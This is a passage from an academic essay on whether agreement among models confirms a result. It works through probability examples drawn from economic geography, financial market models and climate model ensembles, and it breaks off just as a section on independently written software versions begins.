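Schupbach also applies his account to models, so deriving the Volterra principle for prey that can hide counts as eliminating a rival explanation. Dethier argues more generally that agreement among models supports a claim by exactly the same rules as agreement among experiments.

Dethier compares a radar gun with a model of a falling object. If the gun shows that an object is moving at about 10 metres per second after falling for one second, this is evidence of its speed. A model that gives the same figure is also evidence, if we have reason to trust the model. Dethier calls the model's output its report. The theorem for combining two reports does not distinguish between models and instruments:

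joint ratio = *r*₁ × *r*₂ × *s*(true)/*s*(false)

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the likelihood ratios of the two reports, and *s* is how many times more often the reports occur together than they would if they were unrelated. In the example with the shared error, *s* is 1 if the claim is true and about 1.96 if it is false, so the joint ratio is 2.5 × 2.5/1.96, or about 3.2. The second report still adds some support, since one report alone has a ratio of 2.5.

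Critics have given several reasons for treating models differently. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argued that models of the same thing often contradict each other, whereas different instruments do not. Dethier replies that the theorem concerns the models' results, not their assumptions. For example, Newton's physics and general relativity contradict each other but give almost identical answers to many different questions.

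Another objection is that a new experiment adds data and a new model does not. Dethier replies that variety has a benefit apart from adding data. Repeating an experiment many times reduces random error but leaves any bias in the instrument, and only a different instrument can help with that bias. Dethier thinks a second model can help in the same way.

Models share idealizations, but experiments can share doubtful assumptions too, as in the case of the mesosome. Dethier thinks philosophers have unfairly compared Perrin's thirteen methods, which are among the most varied in science, with models that differ only slightly. He still expects models to do worse in practice, because as scientists learn more about a thing, they find more ways to measure it, but it becomes harder to build a new model that fits everything they know.

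Dethier is right that the theorem applies to models, but its implications depend on the numbers put into it. A model's result has a ratio well above 1 only if the model would probably have given a different result had the world been different. We have good reason to believe this of a model of the solar system that has predicted many eclipses. For Volterra's equations, the ratio is close to 1 unless we have evidence that they fit the orchard in question. In this case, Dethier's rule gives nearly the same conclusion as Orzack and Sober's argument.

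### Harris on explaining why models agree

Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts that Schupbach's account works for Brownian motion but argues that it fails for most of the models scientists care about. Moving water molecules explain why powdered glass moves in water, but what will happen in an orchard can't explain what follows from a model's equation. To explain why two models of the orchard agree, we would have to suppose that their result is true of the orchard and that both models are adequate for finding this out, and not just by luck.

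Harris's main example comes from the philosopher Eric Winsberg, who had extended Schupbach's account to climate models. Two simulations use incompatible formulas for cloud formation, and both imply that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the Earth by more than 2 degrees. If a modeller thinks the difference between the formulas matters, at most one simulation can be adequate except by luck, so the modeller can't explain the agreement by saying that both are adequate. If the modeller thinks the difference doesn't matter, the simulations were bound to agree, so the second one could not eliminate anything. Harris adds that a modeller who is unsure whether the difference matters is only unsure which of these problems applies, so Schupbach's account fails here too.

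This last step seems wrong, because an unsure modeller can give some probability to each possibility. Suppose that after the first simulation, the modeller gives 0.3 to the possibility that both simulations are adequate and the warming really exceeds 2 degrees, 0.3 to an error in both simulations that would produce this result anyway, and 0.4 to the result coming only from the first cloud formula. If the second simulation agrees, the last possibility is ruled out and the other two rise to 0.5 each. Schupbach's conditions are satisfied, and the agreement has supported the favoured explanation.

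But the agreement has given just as much support to the hypothesis that the simulations share an error. If the warming has a 0.3 chance of exceeding 2 degrees when the simulations are not adequate, the agreement raises the probability of such warming from 0.51 to 0.65. More simulations with the same error would leave it at 0.65.

Harris does not deny that agreement among models can be valuable, and sees more promise in approaches that do without such explanations, including Lehtinen's. In one of Harris's examples, a detective questions people in a room and knows that exactly one of them witnessed a murder. If they all name the same suspect, it can't be because they all saw the crime, but their agreement is still evidence that the suspect is guilty. Suppose that there are four people in the room and five equally likely suspects, and that anyone who saw nothing names a suspect at random. The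 suspect named by the first person questioned has a 0.4 probability of being guilty. This rises to 0.6 if the second person names the same suspect, 0.8 if the third does too, and 1 if all four agree.

The conclusion is certain only if we know that there is a witness. If there is a 50 percent chance that the room contains one, all four people naming the same suspect raises the probability of guilt only to 0.6, and it would still be 0.6 if more people were in the room and they all agreed. The agreement also leaves the chance that there was a witness at 50 percent, because four guessers are as likely to all name the same suspect as three guessers and a witness.

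## Economic models of where industry settles, and the assumptions that are never varied

Harris's detective can be certain of what the witnesses agree on only if at least one of them saw the murder. Economists who compare models are rarely in that position, because they know that every model contains false assumptions, and they can seldom run an experiment on a whole economy. They still spend a good deal of time rederiving familiar results from slightly different assumptions, as they have with Paul Krugman's 1991 model of where factories settle. Philosophers disagree about what economists gained from this.

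### Why industry gathers when transport becomes cheap

In 1991, a quarter of Americans were crowded into one section of the East Coast, although much of the country's thinly populated land is fertile. Krugman (1991), in *Increasing Returns and Economic Geography*, asked why manufacturing gathers in one or a few regions while the others supply food. Geographers already had an informal answer, which they had used to explain the growth of the American manufacturing belt in the late nineteenth century. Krugman wanted to put that answer into a simple but rigorous model.

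The model has two regions, east and west. Farmers are split equally between them and cannot move, while workers, who make manufactured goods, can. Each firm makes one product and has a fixed cost, so it saves money by producing everything in one place and shipping some of it to the other region. Only a fraction *T* of the shipped goods arrives, as if the rest had melted on the way, so economists call this an iceberg transport cost.

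Two forces pull industry together. Firms want to be near most of their customers, who include workers. Workers want to live where firms make most of the goods, because goods are cheaper there. Competition pushes industry apart, because a firm in the emptier region has few rivals for the local farmers' business.

Suppose there are 35 farmers in each region and 30 workers in total, and everyone spends 30 percent of their income on manufactures. If one product's price rises by 1 percent relative to the others, its sales fall by 4 percent. Krugman's main example uses these proportions. Suppose all the workers live in the east, which then has 65 percent of the country's income. A firm that moved west would have to pay its workers more, because they would have to import nearly all their manufactures. In the table, an eastern firm's wage and total sales are both set to 1.

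| Goods that arrive | Wage in the west | Sales in the east | Sales in the west | Total sales | Sales needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1.23 | 0.04 | 1.50 | 1.54 | 1.23 |
| 75 percent | 1.09 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 1.09 |

When half the goods are lost in transit, eastern products cost westerners twice as much as they cost easterners. A firm that moves west then has such an advantage in selling to the farmers there that it can pay the higher wage and still profit, so the concentration breaks up. When three quarters of the goods arrive, that advantage is smaller, and moving would also lose the firm about two thirds of its sales in the larger eastern market, so it stays in the east.

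Krugman put the comparison into one expression, the firm's total sales divided by the sales it needs:

*v* = ½*T*^(*μσ*) × [(1 + *μ*)*T*^(*σ*−1) + (1 − *μ*)*T*^(−(*σ*−1))]

Here *μ* is the share of income spent on manufactures (0.3) and *σ* is the sensitivity of sales to price (4). Industry stays concentrated if *v* is below 1. With these values, *v* is 1.25 when half the goods shipped arrive, 1 when about 58 percent arrive, and 0.78 when three quarters arrive.

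The threshold is slightly different if the workers start out evenly split between the regions. With these values, the even split is stable until about 61 percent of goods arrive. Between 58 and 61 percent, either an even split or concentration in one region can last, so the outcome depends on where industry was to begin with.

### What later models replaced

Krugman made two assumptions "for tractability": farm goods cost nothing to ship, and a fraction of manufactured goods melts in transit, like an iceberg. He also used a convenient demand function from Avinash Dixit and Joseph Stiglitz, in which the elasticity *σ* is the same at every price. In 1998 he described the field as depending on "Dixit-Stiglitz, icebergs, evolution, and the computer". "Evolution" meant that workers gradually move to the region that currently pays better, and economists needed the computer because they could rarely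 solve the models by hand.

Ottaviano and Thisse (1999), in *Agglomeration and Trade Revisited*, replaced all four. In their model, demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, so buyers become more sensitive at higher prices. Firms pay a fixed charge for each unit they ship. This is more realistic than assuming that goods melt in transit, which makes a product's shipping cost double whenever its price doubles. They solved the model with simple algebra and also worked out what happens when workers consider their future earnings.

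Industry still gathers in one region when the transport charge falls below a threshold. If the immobile population is small enough, industry gathers at any charge that permits trade, as it does in Krugman's model when economies of scale are very strong or spending on manufactures is very high. Unlike Krugman's model, however, this one has no range of charges in which industry can stay either evenly spread or concentrated, because concentration becomes sustainable at the same charge at which an even spread becomes unstable. Krugman's model therefore gives no good reason to expect such a range in a real economy. When workers look ahead, their expectations can decide which region gets the industry, but only if transport costs are intermediate and the regions start out fairly equal.

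Ottaviano and Thisse took their results to suggest that a whole class of models would behave like Krugman's. This was a conjecture, since agreement between two models does not prove anything about the rest of the class.

Other economists let factories employ immobile workers as well as mobile ones, and industry still gathered. But Krugman had also assumed, for tractability, that farm goods cost nothing to ship. In a model that Ottaviano and Thisse discussed in 2004, farm goods are expensive to ship. Industry then stays spread out even when manufactures are cheap to ship, because workers crowded into one region would have to pay to import food.

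*Regional Specialization and Transport Costs* (Tabuchi and Thisse 2002) removes the immobile farmers. Everyone in the model can move, but crowding into a region creates urban costs. Industries whose goods are expensive to ship tend to be more concentrated than those whose goods are cheap to ship, whereas in Krugman's model expensive transport keeps industry spread out. This makes sense once there are no scattered farmers to supply. A firm that can ship cheaply gains little from being near its customers, so it has less reason to put up with the costs of a city.

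### Robustness analysis as a guard against error

Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010), in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, interpret this literature as robustness analysis that economists carry out collectively, often without calling it that. They take the core assumptions to be that firms have economies of scale and some power over prices, that goods cost something to ship, and that some people can move while others cannot. They divide the auxiliary assumptions into tractability assumptions, such as the assumption that goods melt in transit, and what they call Galilean assumptions. A Galilean assumption leaves out a cause that the modeller knows or presumes to have an effect, as when a physicist ignores air resistance.

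Physicists can, in principle, use a fundamental theory to calculate how much an idealization distorts a result. Economists have no such theory, so they have to replace the suspect assumption and see how that affects the result. Kuorikoski and colleagues think this explains why complaints that a model is unrealistic get little attention in economics journals unless the critic also builds another model and shows whether the conclusion changes.

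Kuorikoski and colleagues concede that surviving such replacements makes a result more credible only if the core has some empirical merit. They also argue that the two demand functions are independent, meaning that an error caused by one gives no reason to expect the same error from the other. Both functions are false, but in Krugman's model buyers' sensitivity to price is constant and prices do not depend on where firms are, while in the later model both vary. An error that comes from holding them constant should not recur when they vary.

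They regard a failure of robustness as a serious problem only when it involves tractability assumptions, because it then suggests that the result is an artefact. Free transport of farm goods seems to be such a case, since Krugman assumed it for tractability. With only two regions, a region either imports or exports food, so costly transport would create an artificial jump at the point where the regions are equal.

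Kuorikoski and colleagues nevertheless classify free farm transport as a Galilean assumption. On their reading, the later model showed that expensive farm transport is a further cause that keeps industry apart, and the theorem still holds other things equal. They admit that economists sometimes reclassify an assumption after a failure and can be wrong to do so. The reclassification is reasonable here, because food does cost money to ship. But the same move can save the theorem from almost any failure that has an economic interpretation, and each time it adds to the list of things that must be equal. A historian who wants to explain the American manufacturing belt would also need to know how the railways changed the price of shipping grain.

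### Assumptions that cannot be changed alone, or at all

Kuorikoski and colleagues set out to answer critics including Cartwright, who objected in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness* (1991) that rival models contradict one another. Her objection applies to transport costs, since a cost cannot be both a fixed charge and a fixed share of the goods. At most one of the models is right about it, and their agreement does not show which. The defenders can accept this, because they claim only that the choice makes no difference to the result. In 2006 Cartwright also complained that economists rarely test the tractability assumptions, although these need testing most.

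The philosopher Chiara Lisciandra objected in 2017 that modellers often cannot change a tractability assumption without changing others. Ottaviano and Thisse's model is an example. To use the new demand function, they had to give every consumer an initial stock of farm goods. They also set the cost of making each additional unit to zero, which their demand function allows but Krugman's does not. In their model, a person whose wage doubles buys no more manufactures than before. Comparing the two models therefore cannot show the effect of the new demand function alone.

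Replacing many assumptions at once still shows that none of the replaced ones is necessary, but the old and new sets may lead to the result in different ways. In Ottaviano and Thisse's model, prices fall in a region when more firms settle there, which attracts workers. They note that Krugman's model lacks this effect. Industry therefore gathers in both models, but partly for different reasons.

In *Buyer beware* (2011), Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova argue that robustness analysis usually discharges only some of a model's idealizations, and that the independence of different models' assumptions has been "greatly exaggerated". The models of where industry settles have the first problem. Krugman's model and Ottaviano and Thisse's both assume that all consumers have the same tastes, that each firm makes one product and is too small to affect the market, and that new firms enter until profits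 are zero.

The core is also idealized. It includes firms having some power over prices, which the models represent with an industry of countless tiny firms, each with a small monopoly. Replacing them with three large carmakers that watch each other's decisions would change the core, so no comparison that holds the core fixed can discharge this idealization. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova conclude that robustness analysis is a method of discovery. This fits the case of farm goods, where a failure led economists to a cause they had left out.

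In *Robustness analysis disclaimer* (2012), Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni answered both criticisms by clarifying their earlier argument, which does not need whole models to be independent. They had already conceded that models in one field share most of their assumptions, and had asked for independence only between an assumption and its replacement. They had also conceded that economists had not checked every assumption. Their reply defends the modest claim that the evidence comes by degrees, but it does not show that the undischarged assumptions are harmless.

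Fuller and Schulz (2021) offer another defence, which applies when the models' idealizations together cover all the possibilities, as in Levins's argument about exhaustive alternatives. Few assumptions in economic geography meet this condition. Shipping food is either cheap or expensive, so a pair of models can cover both cases, but the two models give different results. Models with the two demand functions give the same result, but indefinitely many other demand functions are possible.

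### A remarkable coincidence

Kuorikoski and colleagues also adopted Wimsatt's argument that agreement among independent methods would be a remarkable coincidence if their conclusion were false. Harris objected that the models share a core and may all produce the result for that reason, so their agreement need not be a coincidence even if the result is false of the target system.

Lehtinen, one of the 2010 paper's three authors, accepts this in *Derivational Robustness and Independence*. For high confidence, he requires what he calls absolute independence, which means that every assumption in the family of models is either true or demonstrably unnecessary for the result. This condition is hard to establish.

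He illustrates the difficulty with transport costs. Deriving the result with both the iceberg and the fixed charge cannot show that it holds without the assumptions they share. In his example, the shared assumption is that transport costs rise with distance, which is true and therefore harmless. But both also assume that the cost per unit is the same however much a firm ships. This is false for many industries, because freight often gets cheaper in bulk, and switching from one transport cost to the other would never reveal whether the result depends on it.

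Lehtinen still argues that robustness has some value without absolute independence. Otherwise, no derivation would have any value until someone eliminated the last false assumption, and that final derivation would provide all the support. It is more sensible to say that each derivation removes a possible source of error.

### Two models of a stock market

In *Confirmation by Robustness Analysis*, Casini and Landes (2022) use probability theory to defend the stronger claim that agreement among highly idealized models can sometimes confirm a hypothesis about the world. Their example is the behaviour of financial prices.

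If all traders are rational and alike, prices should reflect the available information, and past price movements should not help anyone predict future ones. Price changes over a year roughly follow a bell curve, but too many daily changes are very small or very large to fit one, and large changes tend to follow large changes. Economists call such regularities the stylized facts of finance.

Many economists have tried to explain these facts while keeping the assumption of rational expectations. Some added false signals that traders follow because others do, and others added prices that adjust slowly or banks that cannot tell what a borrower's assets are worth. According to Casini and Landes, these models still have difficulty explaining the facts. Since economists varied the auxiliary assumptions many times and kept rational expectations, the repeated failures give some reason to suspect that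 assumption.

Two other models drop the assumption that traders are alike. Thomas Lux and Michele Marchesi borrowed from the physics of fluids that change state. Some of their traders buy when an asset's price is below its underlying value, others follow trends and opinion, and traders can switch groups. W. Brian Arthur, Blake LeBaron and colleagues borrowed from natural selection, and their traders' strategies compete and evolve. Both models reproduce several of the stylized facts. Casini and Landes argue that the models' agreement can confirm the hypothesis that differences among traders are necessary for these facts.

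They also found that in some cases repeating one model confirms more than building another, and they attribute this to auxiliary assumptions that are not independent. An invented calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose an economist gives the hypothesis a probability of 0.5. A model with sound auxiliary assumptions always reproduces the facts if the hypothesis is true and never does if it is false. A model with unsound ones reproduces them by luck in a certain share of runs, whether or not the hypothesis is true.

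| Evidence | 30% of models sound, luck in 1 run out of 2 | 10% of models sound, luck in 1 run out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One successful run | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| The same model succeeds again with new random numbers | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| An independent model also succeeds | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| A second model, adjusted until it matches the first, also succeeds | 0.65 | 0.61 |

The adjusted model adds nothing, because its designers would have made it agree in any case. Running the first model again adds more, because the second run could have failed. In the last column, a rerun adds more than even an independent model does. An unsound model would rarely succeed twice by luck, so a second success is good evidence that the first model is sound, whereas a new model starts with only a 10 percent chance of being sound. In this example a further success never lowers the probability, but a success from a different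 model may raise it by less than a rerun would have.

Casini and Landes prove only that confirmation is possible under certain constraints on the probabilities, and they decline to estimate its strength. In their case, two successful models with varied traders suggest that such variety can be enough, given suitable auxiliary assumptions, but these models do not show that it is necessary. That claim depends on the failures of models without varied traders.

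Besides variety among traders, the two successful models share imperfectly rational traders and price movements that can reinforce themselves. We therefore cannot tell from their agreement which of these features produces the stylized facts. A model in which traders are all alike but imperfectly rational would be a better test of the hypothesis than a third model in which they are both varied and imperfectly rational.

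## Climate models that agree but share code, data and omissions

Like economists, climate scientists cannot experiment on the whole system they study. But they have more than a century of temperature measurements, and their models are detailed enough for them to check whether different models make the same mistakes.

A global climate model divides the atmosphere and oceans into boxes and calculates how air, water and heat move between them. As Lloyd (2014) explains in *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue*, the equations for large-scale movements come from established physics. But clouds are too small to appear in the boxes, which are typically 100 to 300 kilometres wide, so modellers use a parameterization, a small model that estimates their overall effect from the conditions in each box. A climate model with no cloud parameterization breaks down, so modellers can replace their idealizations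 about clouds but always need some.

A multi-model ensemble is a set of climate models used to run the same experiment, such as a doubling of carbon dioxide. The best-known ensembles come from CMIP, an international project that generally accepts results from any modelling centre willing to take part. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, uses these ensembles in its reports.

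Every model in these ensembles shows warming when greenhouse gases increase, and the IPCC called them unanimous on this in 2007. They disagree about the amount of warming, which is usually measured by climate sensitivity, or how much the Earth would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Climate sensitivity ranged from 2.1 to 4.7 degrees Celsius in the models that the IPCC reviewed in 2013. The models disagree more about rainfall and about particular regions.

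### Family trees

Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, compared patterns of temperature or rainfall in control simulations, where nothing outside the climate system changes. They grouped the most similar models together, then the most similar groups, to produce a kind of family tree. Models that appeared close together on the tree included those from the same institution, those that shared an atmospheric component, and successive versions of one model.

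Knutti, Masson and Gettelman (2013) examined the next generation of models in *Climate model genealogy: Generation CMIP5 and how we got there*. The new models matched observations better than the older models, and the poorest had disappeared. But most of the new models were closely tied to their predecessors, and some modelling groups had exchanged ideas and code.

Two models may produce similar output because both are accurate. Similar errors are stronger evidence of a common origin, because a model can get rainfall wrong in many ways. Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, compared the errors of 24 models in simulating the climate of 1979 to 1999, using 35 quantities, including rainfall, cloudiness and wind. At each point on the map, they subtracted the observed value from the simulated one and divided the difference by how much the observed value normally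 varies.

Each model had an error map for each quantity. If the models were unrelated, the correlations between their maps would be about zero. For most quantities, the average correlation between pairs of models was between 0.2 and 0.6.

Pennell and Reichler then estimated how many independent models would contain the same amount of information. One of their methods starts from a square table of the correlations between all the models, with 1 wherever a model meets itself. The effective number of models is the square of the actual number divided by the sum of the squares of all the entries. For 24 unrelated models this is 24²/24, or 24, and for 24 identical models it is 24²/24², or 1. If every pair of *n* models has the same correlation *r*, the formula becomes:

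effective number = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*²)

| Actual models | Effective models, *r* = 0.3 | Effective models, *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| 12 | 6.0 | 3.2 |
| 24 | 7.8 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 10.1 | 3.9 |

When the correlation is 0.5, the effective number of models never exceeds 4, however large the ensemble. This limit has the same cause as the one in the shared-error calculation, where further reports stopped raising the probability.

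This method gave an effective number of only three to four for the real ensemble. Pennell and Reichler then removed the error pattern that the models had in common to see whether any similarity remained, and the effective number rose to about 7.5. A second method, whose calculation already removes most of the common pattern, gave about 9. They calculated that adding one more model would increase the information by 1 to 1.5 percent, compared with 4.2 percent if the models were independent.

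Shared code explains only part of the similarity between models. The most similar pairs came from the same centre or shared components, but leaving out six close relatives raised the effective number of models by less than 10 percent. Modellers at different centres also use similar grid box sizes, numerical methods and parameterizations.

The figure of 7.5 is an average of estimates that ranged from about 3 to 15, depending on the quantity. The low estimates came from quantities that vary smoothly over the globe. Maps of these quantities contain few separate features, so some of the resemblance between models may be due to chance. The formula also squares the correlations, so two models with opposite errors count as dependent even though their errors would cancel in an average. The errors concern the present climate, whereas a forecast depends on how a model responds to more carbon dioxide.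 Pennell and Reichler thought it reasonable to suspect that the similarities carry over to that response. Their results are good evidence that the 24 models are equivalent to fewer than 24 independent ones, but they do not establish exactly how many.

### Weights, and models that warm too fast

Suppose three of four models share most of their code and have a climate sensitivity of 3 degrees, while the fourth has one of 5 degrees. The plain average is 3.5, but treating the three related models as one gives 4. *A Representative Democracy to Reduce Interdependency in a Multi-Model Ensemble* (Sanderson, Knutti and Caldwell, 2015) proposes a way to reduce this kind of dependence. Other scientists give more weight to models that simulate the past well. According to *Seeing Through the Forecast Clutter* (2026), climate forecasters increasingly use both kinds of weights.

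There is still no standard method for weighting the models in an ensemble. *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026) quotes the IPCC's 2021 report, which found that "no universal, robust method" was available. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) says that historical data have not identified a best model, and that nobody has shown that skill at simulating the past implies skill at predicting the future.

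According to the same paper, we shouldn't read too much into the success of averages, because it may follow from algebra alone. For example, if the true sensitivity is 3 degrees and two models give 4 and 5, their squared errors are 1 and 4, which average 2.5. The models' average is 4.5, which has a squared error of 2.25. The average does better than a typical model even though both models overestimate the sensitivity.

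The choice of weights mattered more once several models prepared for the 2021 report had sensitivities above 5 degrees, largely because their clouds amplify warming more strongly. The IPCC judged from several kinds of evidence that the real value was very likely between 2 and 5 degrees. For global temperature, it therefore combined the models' projections with observed warming and its own estimate of sensitivity, instead of taking a plain average.

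A good match with past warming does not show that a model has the right sensitivity. The climate scientist Jeffrey Kiehl pointed out in 2007 that models with very different sensitivities had all reproduced twentieth-century warming, because the more sensitive ones included less total heating. Air pollution cools the planet by an uncertain amount, so modellers could reasonably choose different values for this cooling.

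Suppose that one model warms by 0.4 degrees for each extra watt of heating per square metre, and its net heating over the century is 2 watts. Another warms by 0.8 degrees per watt, and its net heating is 1 watt. Both warm by 0.8 degrees, about as much as the Earth did. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 4 watts, which would eventually warm the first model by 1.6 degrees and the second by 3.2. (This ignores the time the oceans take to warm.)

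*Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* describes minimax regret, a way to choose policies without weighting the models. Policymakers treat each model as possibly correct. For each policy, they find the most it could cost beyond the best policy under the same model, then choose the policy for which this excess is smallest. Suppose deep emissions cuts cost 3 units under either of two models, while modest cuts cost 1 under the less sensitive model and 9 under the more sensitive one. Deep cuts could cost at most 2 units more than modest cuts, while modest cuts could cost 6 more than deep cuts, so policymakers would choose deep cuts. But the method uses only the models in the ensemble, so it cannot protect against an omission they all share.

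### What Parker thinks agreement would need

In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), the philosopher Wendy Parker examined whether agreement among models gives scientists special reason to accept a prediction they do not already consider settled, such as that a region's rainfall will fall by a tenth this century. She considered whether agreement could show that a prediction is probably true, justify much more confidence in it, or make the evidence for it more secure.

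The argument for truth resembles the case in which Orzack and Sober accepted robustness, but it requires only that at least one model is probably right about the rainfall, not that any model is true.

There has to be a reason to think that one of the models is accurate. It could come from how scientists assembled the ensemble, if they had covered the plausible ways of representing the climate, but CMIP did not, because it took whatever models the centres had built. It could also come from a record of successful predictions, but nobody can check a prediction about the end of the century in time to use it, and matching the past is weaker evidence because modellers have often adjusted their models to fit it.

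Agreement among models justifies much more confidence in a prediction only if the agreement is much more likely when the prediction is true than when it is false. Parker argued that climate scientists cannot assume this, because the models leave out some of the same processes and idealize others in the same way. Condorcet's jury theorem says that the majority of a large group is almost certain to be right if each voter is right more often than not and the voters err independently. It does not help here, because models with the same omissions and idealizations cannot be assumed to err independently.

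Evidence for a claim is more secure if it would still support the claim even if one of the assumptions behind it turned out to be wrong. A second model adds this security only if it does not rely on the same doubtful assumption, and climate models share many such assumptions.

Parker called her findings disappointing. She concluded that, by any of these arguments, agreement among the models adds little to whatever support the predictions already have. She did not conclude that the predictions are false or that the models are useless.

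### Taking the greenhouse gases out

Lloyd defends agreement for a different purpose, explaining warming that has already happened. She compares 58 twentieth-century simulations from 14 models, all of which include the rise in greenhouse gases. Their average matches the observed warming of about 0.8 degrees. The models represent clouds, ocean mixing and other processes differently, but they share core equations for how greenhouse gases absorb and emit heat.

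She also considers 19 simulations from five models that include only natural causes, such as volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun. These simulations are consistently too cool and do not follow the observed temperatures.

Climate scientists tested whether the increase in greenhouse gases was necessary for the warming in their simulations by removing the increase, and the warming disappeared. Varying only the auxiliary assumptions cannot test whether a model's core is necessary for its result. Weisberg and Reisman, for example, changed how their models represented predators and prey but kept the core in all of them.

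The comparison still relies on the models to simulate natural variation correctly. If they all underestimated how much the oceans can warm the air over several decades, the natural simulations would be too cool. Other observations help to exclude this possibility. If the oceans had warmed the air by releasing heat, they would have cooled, but they have warmed. A brighter sun would have warmed the upper atmosphere as well as the lower, but the upper atmosphere has cooled, as it would if greenhouse gases caused the warming below. Scientists call such distinctive patterns fingerprints.

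Winsberg applies Schupbach's account of ruling out rival explanations to agreement among climate models and to estimates of climate sensitivity from different kinds of evidence, such as temperature records and traces of ancient climates. An error in a cloud parameterization that affects many models cannot affect the chemistry of an ice core.

Lloyd adds that each part of the models has its own evidence. John Tyndall showed in the nineteenth century that carbon dioxide absorbs heat, and measurements support various conflicting cloud parameterizations but are too incomplete to show which is best. Lloyd argues that the core gains support because it produces accurate results when combined with many different assumptions, each with some evidence behind it. She replies to Houkes and Vaesen that robustness can therefore make a family of models more credible.

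Most of the support in this argument comes from Tyndall's experiments, the temperature records and the measurements of clouds. The agreement among the models also shows that the warming does not depend on any one of their cloud parameterizations. With only one model, a critic could reasonably attribute the warming to the way it represents clouds.

Lloyd goes too far when she says that any variety among the models is confirmatory. She asks us to think of them as randomly chosen experiments, but she also notes that scientists assemble ensembles for convenience. If two models differed only in an assumption that nobody suspected of producing the result, their agreement would add almost no confirmation, as in Lehtinen's account.

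She limits her claim to explanation, and uses measles to show how explanation differs from prediction. The virus explains every case of measles, but exposure to it is a poor predictor of illness, because only a small percentage of the people exposed become ill. Similarly, greenhouse gases can explain past warming even if the models that include them predict future warming badly.

### Can the support reach the future?

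Lehtinen argues in *Derivational robustness and indirect confirmation* that evidence about one result can also support another result of the same models. His example comes from climate modelling. He says robustness can make data relevant that nobody knew to be relevant, and can give more weight to data already in use.

Suppose one model has correctly simulated the cooling after a volcanic eruption and also predicts that storms will bring heavier rain as the climate warms. The eruption data then give this prediction some support, because the same equations produce both results. A second model has correctly simulated the increase in water vapour since the 1980s, but nobody has used it to study storms. If somebody does, and it also predicts heavier rain, the water vapour data support the prediction too. The agreement also strengthens the support from the eruption data, because it suggests that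 the heavier rain in both models comes from the equations they share and not from a peculiarity of the first model.

In 2025 McLoone objected to indirect confirmation because nobody can confirm a component they know to be false. In probability theory, no evidence can raise the probability of a statement that starts at zero. The core of a climate model is false if taken literally, since its equations treat the air in each box as uniform. On this view, the eruption data cannot support the prediction about storms by confirming the core.

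The objection holds for the claim that a model is literally true, but not for the claim that it is adequate for a certain purpose, which is what Lloyd thinks scientists confirm. "These equations give the heat trapped by carbon dioxide to within 10 percent" may be true even if the equations contain false assumptions. But Lehtinen's argument then needs an extra step, because equations that are accurate enough to simulate the cooling after an eruption may not be accurate enough to predict rain in a warmer climate. Somebody would have to show that predicting the rain does not require more accuracy than simulating the cooling.

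This helps to explain why the case for human-caused warming is much stronger than the case for any particular sensitivity. Without feedbacks, doubling carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by a little over 1 degree, a figure that comes mostly from the core. Feedbacks, such as extra water vapour and changes in clouds, produce the rest of the warming. Modellers have varied the cloud parameterization many times, and the models still warm but by different amounts, so the core is enough to establish the direction of the change but not its size.

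### Which alternatives does agreement exclude?

Dethier, in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, accepts Parker's conclusion for most questions climate scientists are now working on but rejects her explanation. He thinks the problem lies more in the questions than in the models. If every model has a sensitivity between 1.5 and 4.5 degrees, that can be evidence that the real value lies inside that range rather than outside it. But the models also agree that it lies between 1 and 5 degrees, and their agreement cannot show which range to prefer.

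Many current questions are of the second type. In 2013 the IPCC judged that climate sensitivity was likely between 1.5 and 4.5 degrees, after earlier putting the lower limit at 2. Every model it reviewed had a sensitivity above 2, which was consistent with both lower limits. To choose between them, the IPCC had to consider how the estimates were distributed and what other kinds of evidence implied. Winsberg, as Dethier reads him, also accepts that agreement among the models alone cannot confirm hypotheses about the future.

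Dethier thinks agreement can be strong evidence when the alternatives exclude each other, even if the models are poor. In his example, ten models each give a certain answer 1.5 times as often when it is true as when it is false. He assumes that a false answer would explain their agreement five times as well as a true one, for example because of shared errors. The joint likelihood ratio is then 1.5¹⁰/5, or about 11.5. Someone who began with even odds would then give the answer a probability of 0.92.

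He calls these assumptions overly pessimistic, but a worse case is easy to construct. If the ten models were copies of one another, together they would have the same ratio as one model, 1.5, and the probability would reach only 0.6. In Dethier's terms, a false answer would then explain the agreement about 38 times as well as a true one. Real ensembles fall somewhere between ten copies and ten independent models, and the probability depends heavily on where they fall.

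Dethier also points out that climate models that get a prediction wrong tend to do so in different ways, so they would seldom agree on a false answer. This is less reassuring given Pennell and Reichler's finding that the models' errors in simulating the present climate are clearly similar.

His distinction still explains why agreement is more useful for some claims than for others. "Human activity has warmed the Earth" has one clear alternative, that it has not, and scientists can test that alternative with simulations that leave out added greenhouse gases. A forecast that summers in one river basin will warm by 3.2 degrees has several alternatives, such as 2.8 and 3.6 degrees, and an omission the models share can shift all their forecasts from one value to another.

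Dethier cites research showing that regional climate models, which simulate part of the world in finer detail, underestimated future warming because they left out how plants respond to carbon dioxide. Plants open their pores less when there is more carbon dioxide, so they release less water and the land loses less heat through evaporation. Ten regional models with this omission could agree closely on a summer temperature that is too low. Modellers had to add the plants' response to discover the mistake, and only measurements of real plants could justify adding it.

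## Independently written programs that failed on the same inputs

Software engineers can run separately written programs on a million inputs, check every answer, and count how often the programs fail on the same input, whereas climate scientists have only one past climate to check their models against.

In N-version programming, several programmers or teams write the same program separately from one specification. The versions run side by side, and a voter passes on the answer that most of them give. By the mid-1980s the Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps. The Swedish railways used two to control signals around Gothenburg, and the lights turned red if the programs disagreed.

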